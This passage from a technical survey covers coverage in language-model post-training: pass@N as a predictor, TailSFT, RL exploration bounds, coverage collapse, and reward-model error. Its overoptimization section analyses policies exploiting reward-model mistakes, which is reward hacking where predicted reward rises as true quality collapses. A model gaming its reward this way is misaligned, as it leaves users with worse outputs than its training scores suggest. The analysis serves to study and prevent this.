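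Single-attempt accuracy after supervised fine-tuning was an unreliable predictor of accuracy after reinforcement learning. In one set of Llama 3 models, it explained only 43% of the variation. Repeating the same examples for eight passes instead of two raised accuracy after fine-tuning but lowered it after reinforcement learning, and training on the shortest solutions had a similar effect. Pass@N at large N was a much better predictor.

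The cross-entropy loss on held-out reasoning examples did too. The new predictors explained up to 50 percentage points more of the variation than single-attempt accuracy did. This complicates the case against cross-entropy. When a model overfits repeated examples, its held-out loss rises, which is a useful warning. In the graph experiment, the held-out loss kept improving because the model was fitting the majority of prompts at the expense of the minority, so a developer who looked only at that loss would miss the problem.

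### TailSFT

If a model will have 16 attempts, a response it already gives half the time hardly needs more training, but ordinary fine-tuning continues to make it more likely. Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose the modified loss −log(1 − (1 − π(y|x))^K), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and K is the number of attempts. When π(y|x) = 0.5 and K = 16, this loss is only 0.000015, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary loss, so training does almost nothing to raise the probability further.

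*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect by leaving examples out. It records the loss on every training example before fine-tuning. At each step, it drops the examples whose loss has fallen the most from the recorded value and trains on the rest. Two of the code runs dropped two of every eight examples throughout. The mathematics run and a third code run started with no filtering and gradually increased the share dropped to half.

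They justify comparing with the initial loss by a theorem about a simplified problem without prompts, in which the target is the initial model restricted to correct responses. With the best threshold, this kind of filter gives coverage at least as good as ordinary fine-tuning or a filter with a fixed loss threshold. But if N is at least 1/p, where p is the initial model's chance of a correct response, the initial model already has perfect coverage at N, and the best threshold leaves it unchanged. In that case the theorem shows only that skipping fine-tuning gives coverage at least as good as those two methods. The theorem also assumes that the best threshold is known.

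Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo-3 7B base model on one mathematics dataset and three code datasets. TailSFT had a higher pass@16 than ordinary fine-tuning in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark, while accuracy on a single attempt changed in both directions. The largest gain was in predicting the output of short programs, where pass@16 rose from 24% to 41%. They then ran GRPO from one ordinary and one TailSFT checkpoint for each of the four datasets, and tested the mathematics pair on two benchmarks:

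| Fine-tuning data and test | Pass@16 before RL: ordinary → TailSFT | Pass@1 after RL: ordinary → TailSFT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2, AIME | 15.2% → 18.3% | 14.4% → 15.6% |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, hardest MATH-500 problems | 66.4% → 69.2% | 57.7% → 60.3% |
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 74.7% → 78.8% | 69.6% → 73.5% |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 75.3% → 78.7% | 70.5% → 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 81.2% → 82.4% | 74.7% → 76.3% |

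On all three code datasets, the TailSFT checkpoint did worse on a single attempt than its comparison checkpoint before reinforcement learning, but better afterwards. The six checkpoints for MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, ranked in the same order after reinforcement learning as they had by pass@16 before it. Their earlier single-attempt accuracy predicted that order much less well, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This is a small sample from one base model, but the result matches what Kang and colleagues found in mathematics.

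It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the filter. In the main BigCode and Magicoder comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning used a learning rate 1.5 times as high as TailSFT's. At the same learning rate, the BigCode gain in pass@16 on MBPP+ falls from 4.1 to 2.1 points, while the Magicoder gain stays at about 3.5. Fine-tuning without the filter at half TailSFT's learning rate gave 79.5% on BigCode and 80.7% on Magicoder, both higher than TailSFT. These runs had lower single-attempt accuracy. Reinforcement learning from them would show whether the filter does anything that a lower learning rate can't, but Malladi and colleagues don't report it. The mathematics and OpenCodeInstruct comparisons used equal learning rates, and TailSFT still scored 1.2 to 2.6 points higher after reinforcement learning.

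Some of TailSFT's benefit comes from undoing damage caused by ordinary fine-tuning. The base model's pass@16 on AIME was 20.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 5.7 points, and TailSFT recovered about half of the loss.

The researchers therefore suggest checking for such damage first. For each problem that the base model solves in some but not nearly all sets of 16 attempts, a developer estimates pass@16 before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run as 1 − (1 − p)^16, where p is the single-attempt success rate. If p falls from 0.10 to 0.02 on one problem and rises from 0.15 to 0.50 on another, average single-attempt accuracy goes up, but estimated pass@16 drops by 0.54 on the first problem and rises by only 0.07 on the second. In all 11 cases where the total loss in estimated pass@16 exceeded the total gain, TailSFT improved pass@16 on these problems or left it essentially unchanged. It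 also improved pass@16 in several of the other cases, so the check can miss cases where TailSFT would help.

### What the profile adds to pass@N

When the target is the base model restricted to correct responses, the profile and pass@N both depend only on how p, the base model's probability of answering correctly, varies across prompts. In the profile, a prompt counts as covered if p is above 1/N. Pass@N has a gradual transition instead of a cutoff. For large N, the chance of at least one correct response in N samples is about 10% if p is 0.1/N, 63% if it is 1/N, and almost 100% if it is 10/N. Someone who has measured pass@N for several values of N would learn little more from the profile.

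The coverage profile and pass@N can differ when the target is the data distribution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random reaches a pass@1,000 of 63% without solving anything. Such guesses don't improve the coverage profile, because it compares probabilities of complete solutions. For the same reason, a model can score poorly on the profile for solving a problem in different words from the demonstrations. Chen, Huang and colleagues define a version that compares only final answers, which removes this penalty but lets lucky guesses count again.

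The profile's main practical advantage is that its tournament needs only the probabilities the checkpoints give to existing demonstrations. The tournament could help with tasks such as essay writing, where no program can decide which of N responses is correct, or with problems so hard that measuring pass@N would take millions of samples. So far, Chen, Huang and colleagues have tried it only on the graph task. Held-out loss is the natural baseline for testing the tournament on language models, because it needs the same demonstrations and predicted the results of reinforcement learning well for Kang and colleagues.

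Best-of-N always samples from the base model, so its guarantees depend only on that model's coverage. Reinforcement learning changes the model it samples from, and Huang and colleagues show that coverage can deteriorate during training.

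## Base-model coverage and reinforcement learning

Like best-of-N, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward depends on the model sampling correct responses, because nothing else in the training signal shows what a correct response looks like. The number of responses needed depends on whether one counts responses scored or responses generated.

### Batches without a success

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, averages r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x) over a batch and moves the weights in that direction. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) points towards weights that make response y more likely. If every response fails, every reward r(x,y) is zero, so the weights don't change.

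Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, derive the same result for GRPO, which gives response i in a group the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + c).

Here r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When all responses fail, every rᵢ equals r̄, so every advantage is zero. With eight responses per group, all eight fail 92% of the time if the model solves the problem in 1% of its attempts, and 99.2% of the time if it succeeds in 0.1%.

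A method that compares rewards with a positive baseline, such as the prediction of PPO's value network, can still make the failed responses less likely, but this doesn't indicate which response would have succeeded.

### Few labels, many samples

Foster and colleagues work out both costs for linear softmax policies,

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(⟨θ,φ(x,y)⟩/β),

where φ(x,y) contains d fixed features and θ the weights to be learned. This roughly corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. The learner can reach responses only through a sampling oracle. It submits a prompt and receives one response with its features, and it knows nothing about responses it hasn't drawn.

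Online DPO, where the current model writes both responses, can need many labels if good responses are rare. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem with only two responses, in which the better one is rare under the base model. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. This is 259 rounds at InstructGPT's β of 0.02 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

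Their algorithm, XPO, takes one of the two responses from the base model and adds α · Σ log π(y) to the DPO loss, where the sum runs over those base-model responses and α sets the size of the bonus. Minimizing this term makes typical base-model responses less likely, which pushes the policy towards less familiar ones, while the DPO term keeps it consistent with the comparisons. XPO needs about d²/ε² labels to come within ε of the optimum, however poor the coverage. For 4,096 features and ε = 0.1, this is 1.7 billion labels, ignoring constant factors. The bound shows that good coverage isn't necessary for learning from a limited number of labels, but it doesn't give a realistic labelling budget.

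Sampling is different. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of oracle calls must be at least of order

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)},

where C_cov is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy and R_max is the range of the rewards. The second term is the largest probability ratio that the KL penalty allows.

The proof hides one high-reward response among many others for a single prompt. The learner can look for a policy that produces this response often, but θ must point almost exactly in the right direction, and in d dimensions a guess has an exponentially small chance of doing so. The learner can instead sample from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about C_cov draws. The only other option is to obtain labels for at least an eighth as many responses as exist.

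The short form of the bound assumes that d is at least 1/β³. With R_max = 1, the full bound is the smallest of exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)) and C_cov. For 4,096 features, it is at most 148 samples at β = 0.1 and at most 2.3 at β = 0.02, where the short form doesn't apply because 1/β³ is 125,000. The theorem explains why coverage matters for computation, but it doesn't prove that a last-layer model of this size is hard to train at the KL weights developers use.

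### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and whose sampling cost grows only polynomially with coverage:

1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of responses from the base model. Request scores only for a pair whose feature difference has a large elliptical bonus, then go on to the next prompt. The number of such pairs is limited however many pairs the model generates.
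2. Fit a linear reward to all scores so far.
3. Draw a new response from a policy that favours high predicted rewards but ignores predictions in directions that are still uncertain. To do this, generate base-model responses and accept each with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. This takes about C_cov draws per accepted response.
4. Score the accepted response, add it to the data and return to step 2.

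The number of labels is about d² · R_max²/(β · min{ε, β}) and doesn't depend on coverage. The number of samples is proportional to the coverage coefficient C_cov and to the square of the number of labels. With 4,096 features, R_max = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and C_cov = 500, this gives 1.7 billion labels and more than 10²³ samples. The trained policy still filters base-model responses, so it also needs about C_cov draws each time it answers a prompt.

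This extra sampling has a theoretical justification. Foster and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm that collects labels only on responses drawn directly from linear softmax policies can always keep both the number of labels and the running time polynomial. These algorithms include XPO and other modifications of the DPO loss. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features, so that a policy produces informative responses only if its weights nearly solve the puzzle. This is a worst-case result, so an exploration bonus may still help in ordinary training.

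### Exploring one step at a time

A base model can cover whole responses poorly even if it covers each token well. Suppose that at each step the optimal policy always chooses a particular token, and the base model gives that token a probability of 1/2. The ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the base model's is 2 for each token, but for a response of 100 tokens it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

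Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm can replace the whole-response ratio with the token-level one if it can restart generation from partial responses. It learns the last step first and works backwards, collecting the partial responses that are most informative about each step. The steps can also be longer units, such as lemmas in a proof. However, the result requires the optimal policy to have a linear softmax form at every step, which isn't guaranteed even if it has that form for whole responses.

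Rewarding each step helps more directly. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study prompts with a single correct response of N tokens, each chosen from k options. The model is linear in frozen features, and some weight vector scores each correct token higher than its rivals by a margin γ. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a version of policy gradient needs about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries to raise this probability to 1 − ε. For a model that guesses uniformly, 1/α is kᴺ. A process reward, which checks the response after each token, replaces 1/α with a factor of at most about N · k. Feedback on the first mistake had a similar effect in Xu and colleagues' idealized reasoning problem. In a simulation, success probabilities that started near zero stayed there with outcome rewards but rose with process rewards.

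Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that learning from outcome rewards can require exponentially many queries whatever the algorithm. This is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which assumes that reward differences are linear in the features, so that scoring one response gives information about many others. If only one exact response earns a reward, a failed response rules out little more than itself. RLVR on hard problems is closer to this second case, so the d²/ε² bound is least relevant to the problems where developers would most want a guarantee.

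### How coverage can collapse while reward rises

A base model with good coverage can lose it during training. Huang and colleagues prove this for a single prompt and a softmax policy with a separate logit for each response. They use exact gradients, so unlucky sampling cannot be the cause. The base model's response coverage is at most 6, so it needs no more than six attempts on average to produce an optimal response. But before REINFORCE comes within ε of the maximum reward, the probability of an optimal response falls to about exp(−c/√ε) for some constant c, even though expected reward rises throughout. The number of training steps needed to get that close to the maximum grows at least in proportion to the inverse of that probability.

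REINFORCE changes each response's logit by the learning rate times π(y) · (r(y) − J), where π(y) is the response's probability, r(y) is its reward, and J is the current expected reward. A common response that is fairly good therefore gains faster than a rarer one that is slightly better.

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, and the second-best has a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 1/2. The remaining third of the probability is spread over a million responses with zero reward. At first, the second-best response's logit rises 2.6 times as fast as the best one's. With small steps, training raises the expected reward from 0.64 to about 0.95, while the probability of the best response falls to about 1 in 58 million. At a learning rate of 1/5, that probability takes billions of steps to recover. Best-of-17 sampling from the original model would find the best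 response 95% of the time. The drop depends strongly on how close the two rewards are. If the second-best reward were 0.9, the best response's probability would fall only to about 1 in 420.

In this one-prompt setting, a collapse can happen only with at least three different reward values. With a pass-or-fail reward, the expected reward is the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. The theorem therefore applies most directly to reward-model scores and partial credit. In RLVR, the success rate on one problem can still fall because of sampling noise or because updates for other problems change the same weights. Huang and colleagues deliberately exclude both effects.

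A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't solve the problem. The policy can come within ε of the maximum reward only if the penalty coefficient β is at most of order ε. In Huang and colleagues' construction, a penalty this weak has a noticeable effect only after coverage has become exponentially worse. A strong penalty prevents the collapse but also most of the improvement. In the example, the exact optimum at β = 0.5 gives the best response a probability of only 25%.

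### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues propose keeping the penalty strong and repeatedly resetting its reference to the latest policy. If each round reaches its exact optimum, t rounds multiply each response's base probability by exp(t · r/β) before normalization, so the multiplier depends on the response's reward r and not on how common the response already is. In the example with β = 1, the best response's probability rises from 17% to 22% after one round, 35% after ten and 98% after 100.

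Real training only approximates each round's optimum. The main theorem limits the final shortfall to β · log(2C)/T after T rounds, where C is the base model's response coverage. It requires every new policy to be within a KL divergence of

1/(64 · C · T² · log(eT))

of that round's optimum. With C = 6, β = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.05, the theorem asks for 50 rounds and a KL divergence below about 2 in 10 million in each. It then guarantees that on at least 77% of prompts, the probability of an optimal response never falls below half its starting value. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps before collecting new responses, so the theorem doesn't cover typical runs.

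They also prove that the amount of training required by simplified versions of PPO and of the algorithm behind the Kimi models is polynomial in C. These proofs mostly assume linear softmax policies and a reward that is linear in the same features. For the PPO version without clipping, the number of samples is of order C · B³ · d/ε³, where B is the maximum feature length times the length of the reward's weight vector. With C = 6, B = 1, d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, this is about 200 million responses, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

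Kimi and DeepSeek already reset the reference model during training, so the method is practical. But Huang and colleagues tested its effect on coverage only with exact gradients on a modified version of their toy problem. Resets have not yet been shown to preserve coverage in a language model.

### Raising and lowering the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) manipulated coverage directly by fine-tuning models either to produce a particular film line more often or to avoid it. They then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded only responses containing the exact line, with a penalty for length. The table shows how often each model produced the line in 10,000 samples before and after reinforcement learning.

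| Model | Probability raised first | Unmodified | Probability lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Because the researchers changed the starting probability within each model, differences in size or pretraining can't explain the contrast between the columns. Clay and colleagues say the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but its success rate rose about twentyfold. Qwen2-7B made no progress for 40 steps before it learned the line. If the waiting time is proportional to 1/α, as the theory of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu suggests, Qwen3-1.7B would have needed about 290 steps to reach the same point, so some of the apparent failures may be runs that ended too early.

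The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem. The dense reward came from a language model that gave partial credit for five intermediate results in the known solution. Each figure is the share of 128 attempts that reached the correct answer.

| | Probability raised first | Unmodified | Probability lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
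| After pass-or-fail reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Partial credit greatly improved the unmodified model's success rate. On the film quote, a reward based on edit distance similarly raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50%. Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviours with "vanishing support" in the base model. But these two models already succeeded in 3.9% and 0.5% of attempts before training. With the dense reward, the model that started at zero on the AIME problem earned more partial credit, reaching an average of about 0.6, but it never gave the correct answer in the final test.

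It is also unclear whether the unmodified model learned to reason better, because training and testing used the same problem and the partial credit was based on that problem's solution. However, many of the successful solutions differed from the one the researchers had used for fine-tuning, which is evidence against simple copying. New problems would provide a better test.

### Can training go beyond the base model?

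Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k (another name for pass@N). The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead of its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

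Lucky guesses could explain part of this, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, where the answers are easier to guess than to derive, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base models also received no worked examples of the required format, which should have lowered their scores. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole effect, though the AIME sample is very small.

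Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes existing solutions more likely, adds no new ones, and loses some. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite work in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, without further training, matched or beat reinforcement learning. This also shows how much of the improvement can come from the base model, and large gains from small fine-tuning updates are consistent with that.

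In a more extreme case, Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics problems with random rewards, and its mathematics scores still improved. The rewards contained no information about correctness, so the improvement must have come from tendencies the model already had. The same kind of training lowered the GSM8K score of an OLMo 3 model from 86% to about 32%.

Whether training has gone "beyond" the base model partly depends on how "beyond" is defined. A softmax gives every response some probability, so there is no sharp line between what the base model can and can't produce. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256. Training that raises the success rate to 10% makes the problem look newly solvable, even though the base model could already solve it on rare attempts.

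Longer training can reach such problems. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a run that generates 960 responses to a problem has a 9% chance of finding a solution, while one that generates ten times as many has a 62% chance. Progress on related problems could also raise the success rate during training. The ProRL project reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve. According to Huang and colleagues, the ProRL team found that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model could dominate the loss and slow learning, so they reset the reference periodically. ProRL's results count against the view that RLVR can only narrow a model's abilities, but they don't separate the effect of the resets from that of longer training.

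Cai and colleagues tried to extend the range of problems a model can solve by training it on solutions it rarely or never found itself. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 responses per problem and picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it didn't solve at all. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points, a much smaller decline than Yue and colleagues saw on Minerva.

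Reinforcement learning alone can't explain the 9.8-point gain, because training began with up to 60 solutions from a teacher. The gain agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding on distillation. Together, the results suggest that ordinary RLVR rarely extends a model's range much within a normal training budget. The limit seems to be in finding successes rather than in what reinforcement learning can do with them.

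### What the theory predicted

Some of the agreement between theory and experiment was guaranteed. REINFORCE and GRPO can't reinforce a rewarded line that the model never produces, so the zeros in the film-quote table mostly confirm the update rule, and calling them a coverage failure adds no prediction.

The intermediate probabilities are a better test. On the film quote, models with a higher starting probability generally ended higher, which wasn't guaranteed. But starting probability alone doesn't determine the result. Qwen2-7B rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quote, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose only from 3.9% to 10.2% on the AIME problem with the same kind of reward. A useful theory would also need to account for the number of samples, the length of the response and how much training on one success raises the chance of another.

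It is harder to credit the theory with predicting the decline in pass@k. Foster and colleagues' lower bound, published a month before Yue and colleagues' experiments, implies that rare responses are hard to find, but not that a model will lose responses it could already produce. Coverage collapse describes such a loss, but Huang and colleagues proved it more than a year after the experiments. In their one-prompt setting, it also can't occur with the pass-or-fail rewards that Yue and colleagues studied.

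The most successful prediction so far is about which checkpoint to start from. If coverage matters, pass@N before reinforcement learning should predict the results better than single-attempt accuracy does. It did so in the checkpoint comparisons in mathematics and code. Single-attempt accuracy, which developers would otherwise have used, could easily have been the better predictor.

Experiments with reference resets could similarly test the newer theory. A developer could run RLHF with graded rewards and the same strong KL penalty twice, once with a fixed reference and once with resets, and track how often each model produces the best-scoring kinds of response. A third run with a weak penalty and a fixed reference should reach a high average reward but lose some of those responses. If this third run kept those responses as well as the run with resets, coverage collapse would probably not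 be an important problem in practice.

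## Coverage of preference data and reward-model error

A reward model learned from comparisons is reliable only on responses like those that people or AI judges have already labelled, whereas an accurate checking program can score any response, however unusual. Training changes which responses the reward model has to score. RLHF therefore depends on a second kind of coverage, in which the labelled data include responses like those the trained policy produces.

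### How errors grow during training

Let μ(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the process that produced the labelled data. That process is often the base model, but it can also be a mixture of models and human writers. The coverage of a policy π by the data, which theorists call concentrability, is the largest ratio

C = max π(y|x)/μ(y|x).

Smaller values are better. If e(x,y) is the difference between the predicted and the true reward, then

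E_π[e²] = E_μ[(π/μ) · e²] ≤ C · E_μ[e²].

The equality reweights the labelled responses to match the policy, and the inequality replaces every weight with the largest one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average squared error on the labelled data is 0.01. With C = 5, the average squared error under the trained policy is at most 0.05. With C = 10,000, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because a squared error can't exceed 1.

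A reward model that is completely wrong on 1% of labelled responses and perfect on the rest has an error of 0.01. A policy with C = 5 produces the wrongly scored responses at most 5% of the time, but a policy with C = 100 could produce only those responses. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so C is at most N. Increasing N from 5 to 10,000 raises this bound from 5 to 10,000, but raises the KL divergence from the base model only from 0.8 to 8.2.

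Preference comparisons show only differences between rewards, so the error is defined on pairs of responses, and the coverage ratio applies once for each response in the pair. The factor is therefore C² instead of C, which is 25 when C is 5.

### Covering the best policy or every policy

Suppose training returns the policy π̂ with the highest predicted reward, while π* has the highest true reward r. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* under the reward model r̂,

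shortfall of π̂ ≤ E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

The first term is how much the reward model undervalues the best policy, and the second is how much it overvalues the chosen one. Each is at most √(C · 0.01), where C is the value for that term's policy. If C is 5 for π* and 10,000 for π̂, the terms are at most 0.22 and 10. The guarantee fails even though the data cover the best policy well, because training favours policies that the reward model overvalues.

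Because π̂ isn't known in advance, this argument needs data that cover every policy training could return, a condition called all-policy concentrability. A weaker condition, single-policy concentrability, requires coverage only of the policy one wants to match. Covering every possible policy is infeasible for a language model, because one such policy always gives the response that is rarest in the data. If there are 10^500 possible responses, the rarest has probability at most 10^-500 under the data distribution, so C is at least 10^500.

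### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is the fall in true quality as a policy is pushed harder against a learned reward. Suppose 0.5% of the base model's responses are confident nonsense, which the reward model scores 1 although its true reward is 0. Another 10% are good and 89.5% are ordinary, and the reward model correctly gives these 0.8 and 0.5. Its average squared error is only 0.005. The exact solution of the RLHF objective gives these results:

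| β | KL from base | Largest ratio | Squared error | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.533 | 0.528 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.012 | 0.556 | 0.544 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 8.7 | 0.043 | 0.617 | 0.574 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 41 | 0.20 | 0.767 | 0.564 |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 146 | 0.73 | 0.944 | 0.216 |

The predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then collapses. The squared error is always 0.005 times the largest ratio, so the inequality holds with equality here. A 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues has the same warning as its subtitle, "Low training error does not guarantee low regret".

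Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. As the policy moved away from the base model, the gold reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. The curves varied smoothly with reward-model size and depended only weakly on policy size, though *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the second finding is based on only two policy sizes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO degrades similarly at high KL, even though it trains no separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain.

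Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, and their derivation is a coverage argument. They treat the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a share p suits a given prompt. The best of these 2pM responses exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). A KL budget of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K), and therefore

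gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K reaches about log(pM), further optimization risks exploiting errors in the reward model. For M = 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 if p = 1 and 5.7 if p = 0.001.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The team trained smaller reward models on these labels and recorded the highest gold reward each could reach. A straight line in √log M explained 97–99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% with noisy ones. Straight lines in M or √M fitted far worse, but a line in log M fitted about as well as one in √log M for the smallest reward model. Under the √log M law, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40% if p = 1.

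The fit supports the formula more than the explanation behind it. The test prompts were new, so the reward models must have generalized to responses outside the dataset. The theory allows this only through the share p, which was not measured. The experiments also used best-of-N and reweighted samples instead of training a policy.

### Pessimism and χPO

A pessimistic learner lowers its reward estimates where the data leave the reward uncertain, whereas the optimistic algorithms that choose which responses to label raise theirs. If the lowered estimate never exceeds the true reward, the second term in the shortfall can't be positive, so the shortfall is at most the first term, which depends on how well the data cover π*.

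Estimating this uncertainty directly is difficult for a language model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build pessimism into the penalty instead. They use the average ratio C_π = E_π[π/μ], which is never larger than the maximum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[|e|] ≤ √(C_π · E_μ[e²]).

When the labelled responses come from the base model, C_π equals 1 + 2χ², where χ² is half the average of (π/π_base − 1)² over base-model responses. Penalizing χ² is therefore equivalent to penalizing C_π, the quantity in this bound. KL averages the logarithm of π/π_base, which grows much more slowly.

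For example, one policy keeps 44% of the base model's responses and never gives the rest. Another gives 10% of its probability to a response that the base model produces once in 100,000 attempts, and otherwise barely differs from the base model. Both have a KL divergence of 0.83, but C_π is 2.3 for the first and about 1,000 for the second. If the reward model is completely wrong on 1% of base-model responses, the first policy produces such responses up to 2.3% of the time and the second up to 11%. The χ² penalty is larger for the riskier policy, although the coefficients greatly exaggerate the difference in risk.

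The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π/π_base, χPO uses z + log z, which corresponds to a χ² penalty plus a KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty makes no response more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as it is under π_base. This is because some response must have z ≤ 1, so its z + log z is at most 1, and no other response's value can exceed it by more than 1/β. At β = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under KL alone.

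In the confident-nonsense example, this penalty at β = 0.05 leaves nonsense at 4% of responses and gives a true reward of 0.615, while a KL penalty of any strength gives at most 0.587. But the penalty makes results worse when the reward model is right. In the earlier example with evasive, half-right and correct responses, the correct response gets a probability of 32% at β = 0.1 instead of 97%.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's shortfall against any chosen policy π* is of order

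V · e^(2R) · √(C_π* · log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where R is the range of true rewards, V limits the range of rewards that the policies imply, and Π is the class of policies. The theorem assumes realizability and Bradley–Terry preferences. Since π* can be the base model itself, for which C_π* = 1, enough data ensure that training does little harm. But the best β depends on unknown coverage, and the numbers are not practical. With R = 1, V = 2, C_π* = 5 and the last-layer reward model's log-covering number of 21,700 in place of log|Π|, a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 2.4 billion comparisons, ignoring constants.

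The experiments compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts. The table gives win rates.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the noise. χPO tolerates poor settings much better, as the theory predicts, but its win rate at β = 0.05 also fell with four passes.

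### Fresh responses without fresh labels

RLHF and DPO can start from the same fixed set of comparisons and produce different results. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to which responses each method uses for its KL penalty. RLHF generates new responses during training and measures the penalty on them, while DPO controls the policy only on the labelled responses.

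In one counterexample, the base model produces only two of three possible responses. DPO fits the rewards of both with a small error ε, underestimating each by √ε. This multiplies their probabilities by e^(−√ε/β), and the remaining probability goes to the third response. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 63% of the probability, although no data support it and its KL penalty is infinite.

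If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence of RLHF's policy from the base model is at most 2R′/β, because the policy must do at least as well as the base model on the RLHF objective. Song and colleagues use this bound to prove that RLHF needs coverage only of policies within it, while DPO needs coverage of every policy. In both cases the shortfall is of order C√ε.

The separation between DPO and RLHF is clearer in theory than in actual numbers. A language model gives every response some probability, so C is finite even for DPO, though extremely large. For RLHF with R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, which still allows a policy that always gives a response to which the base model assigns a probability of one in 485 million.

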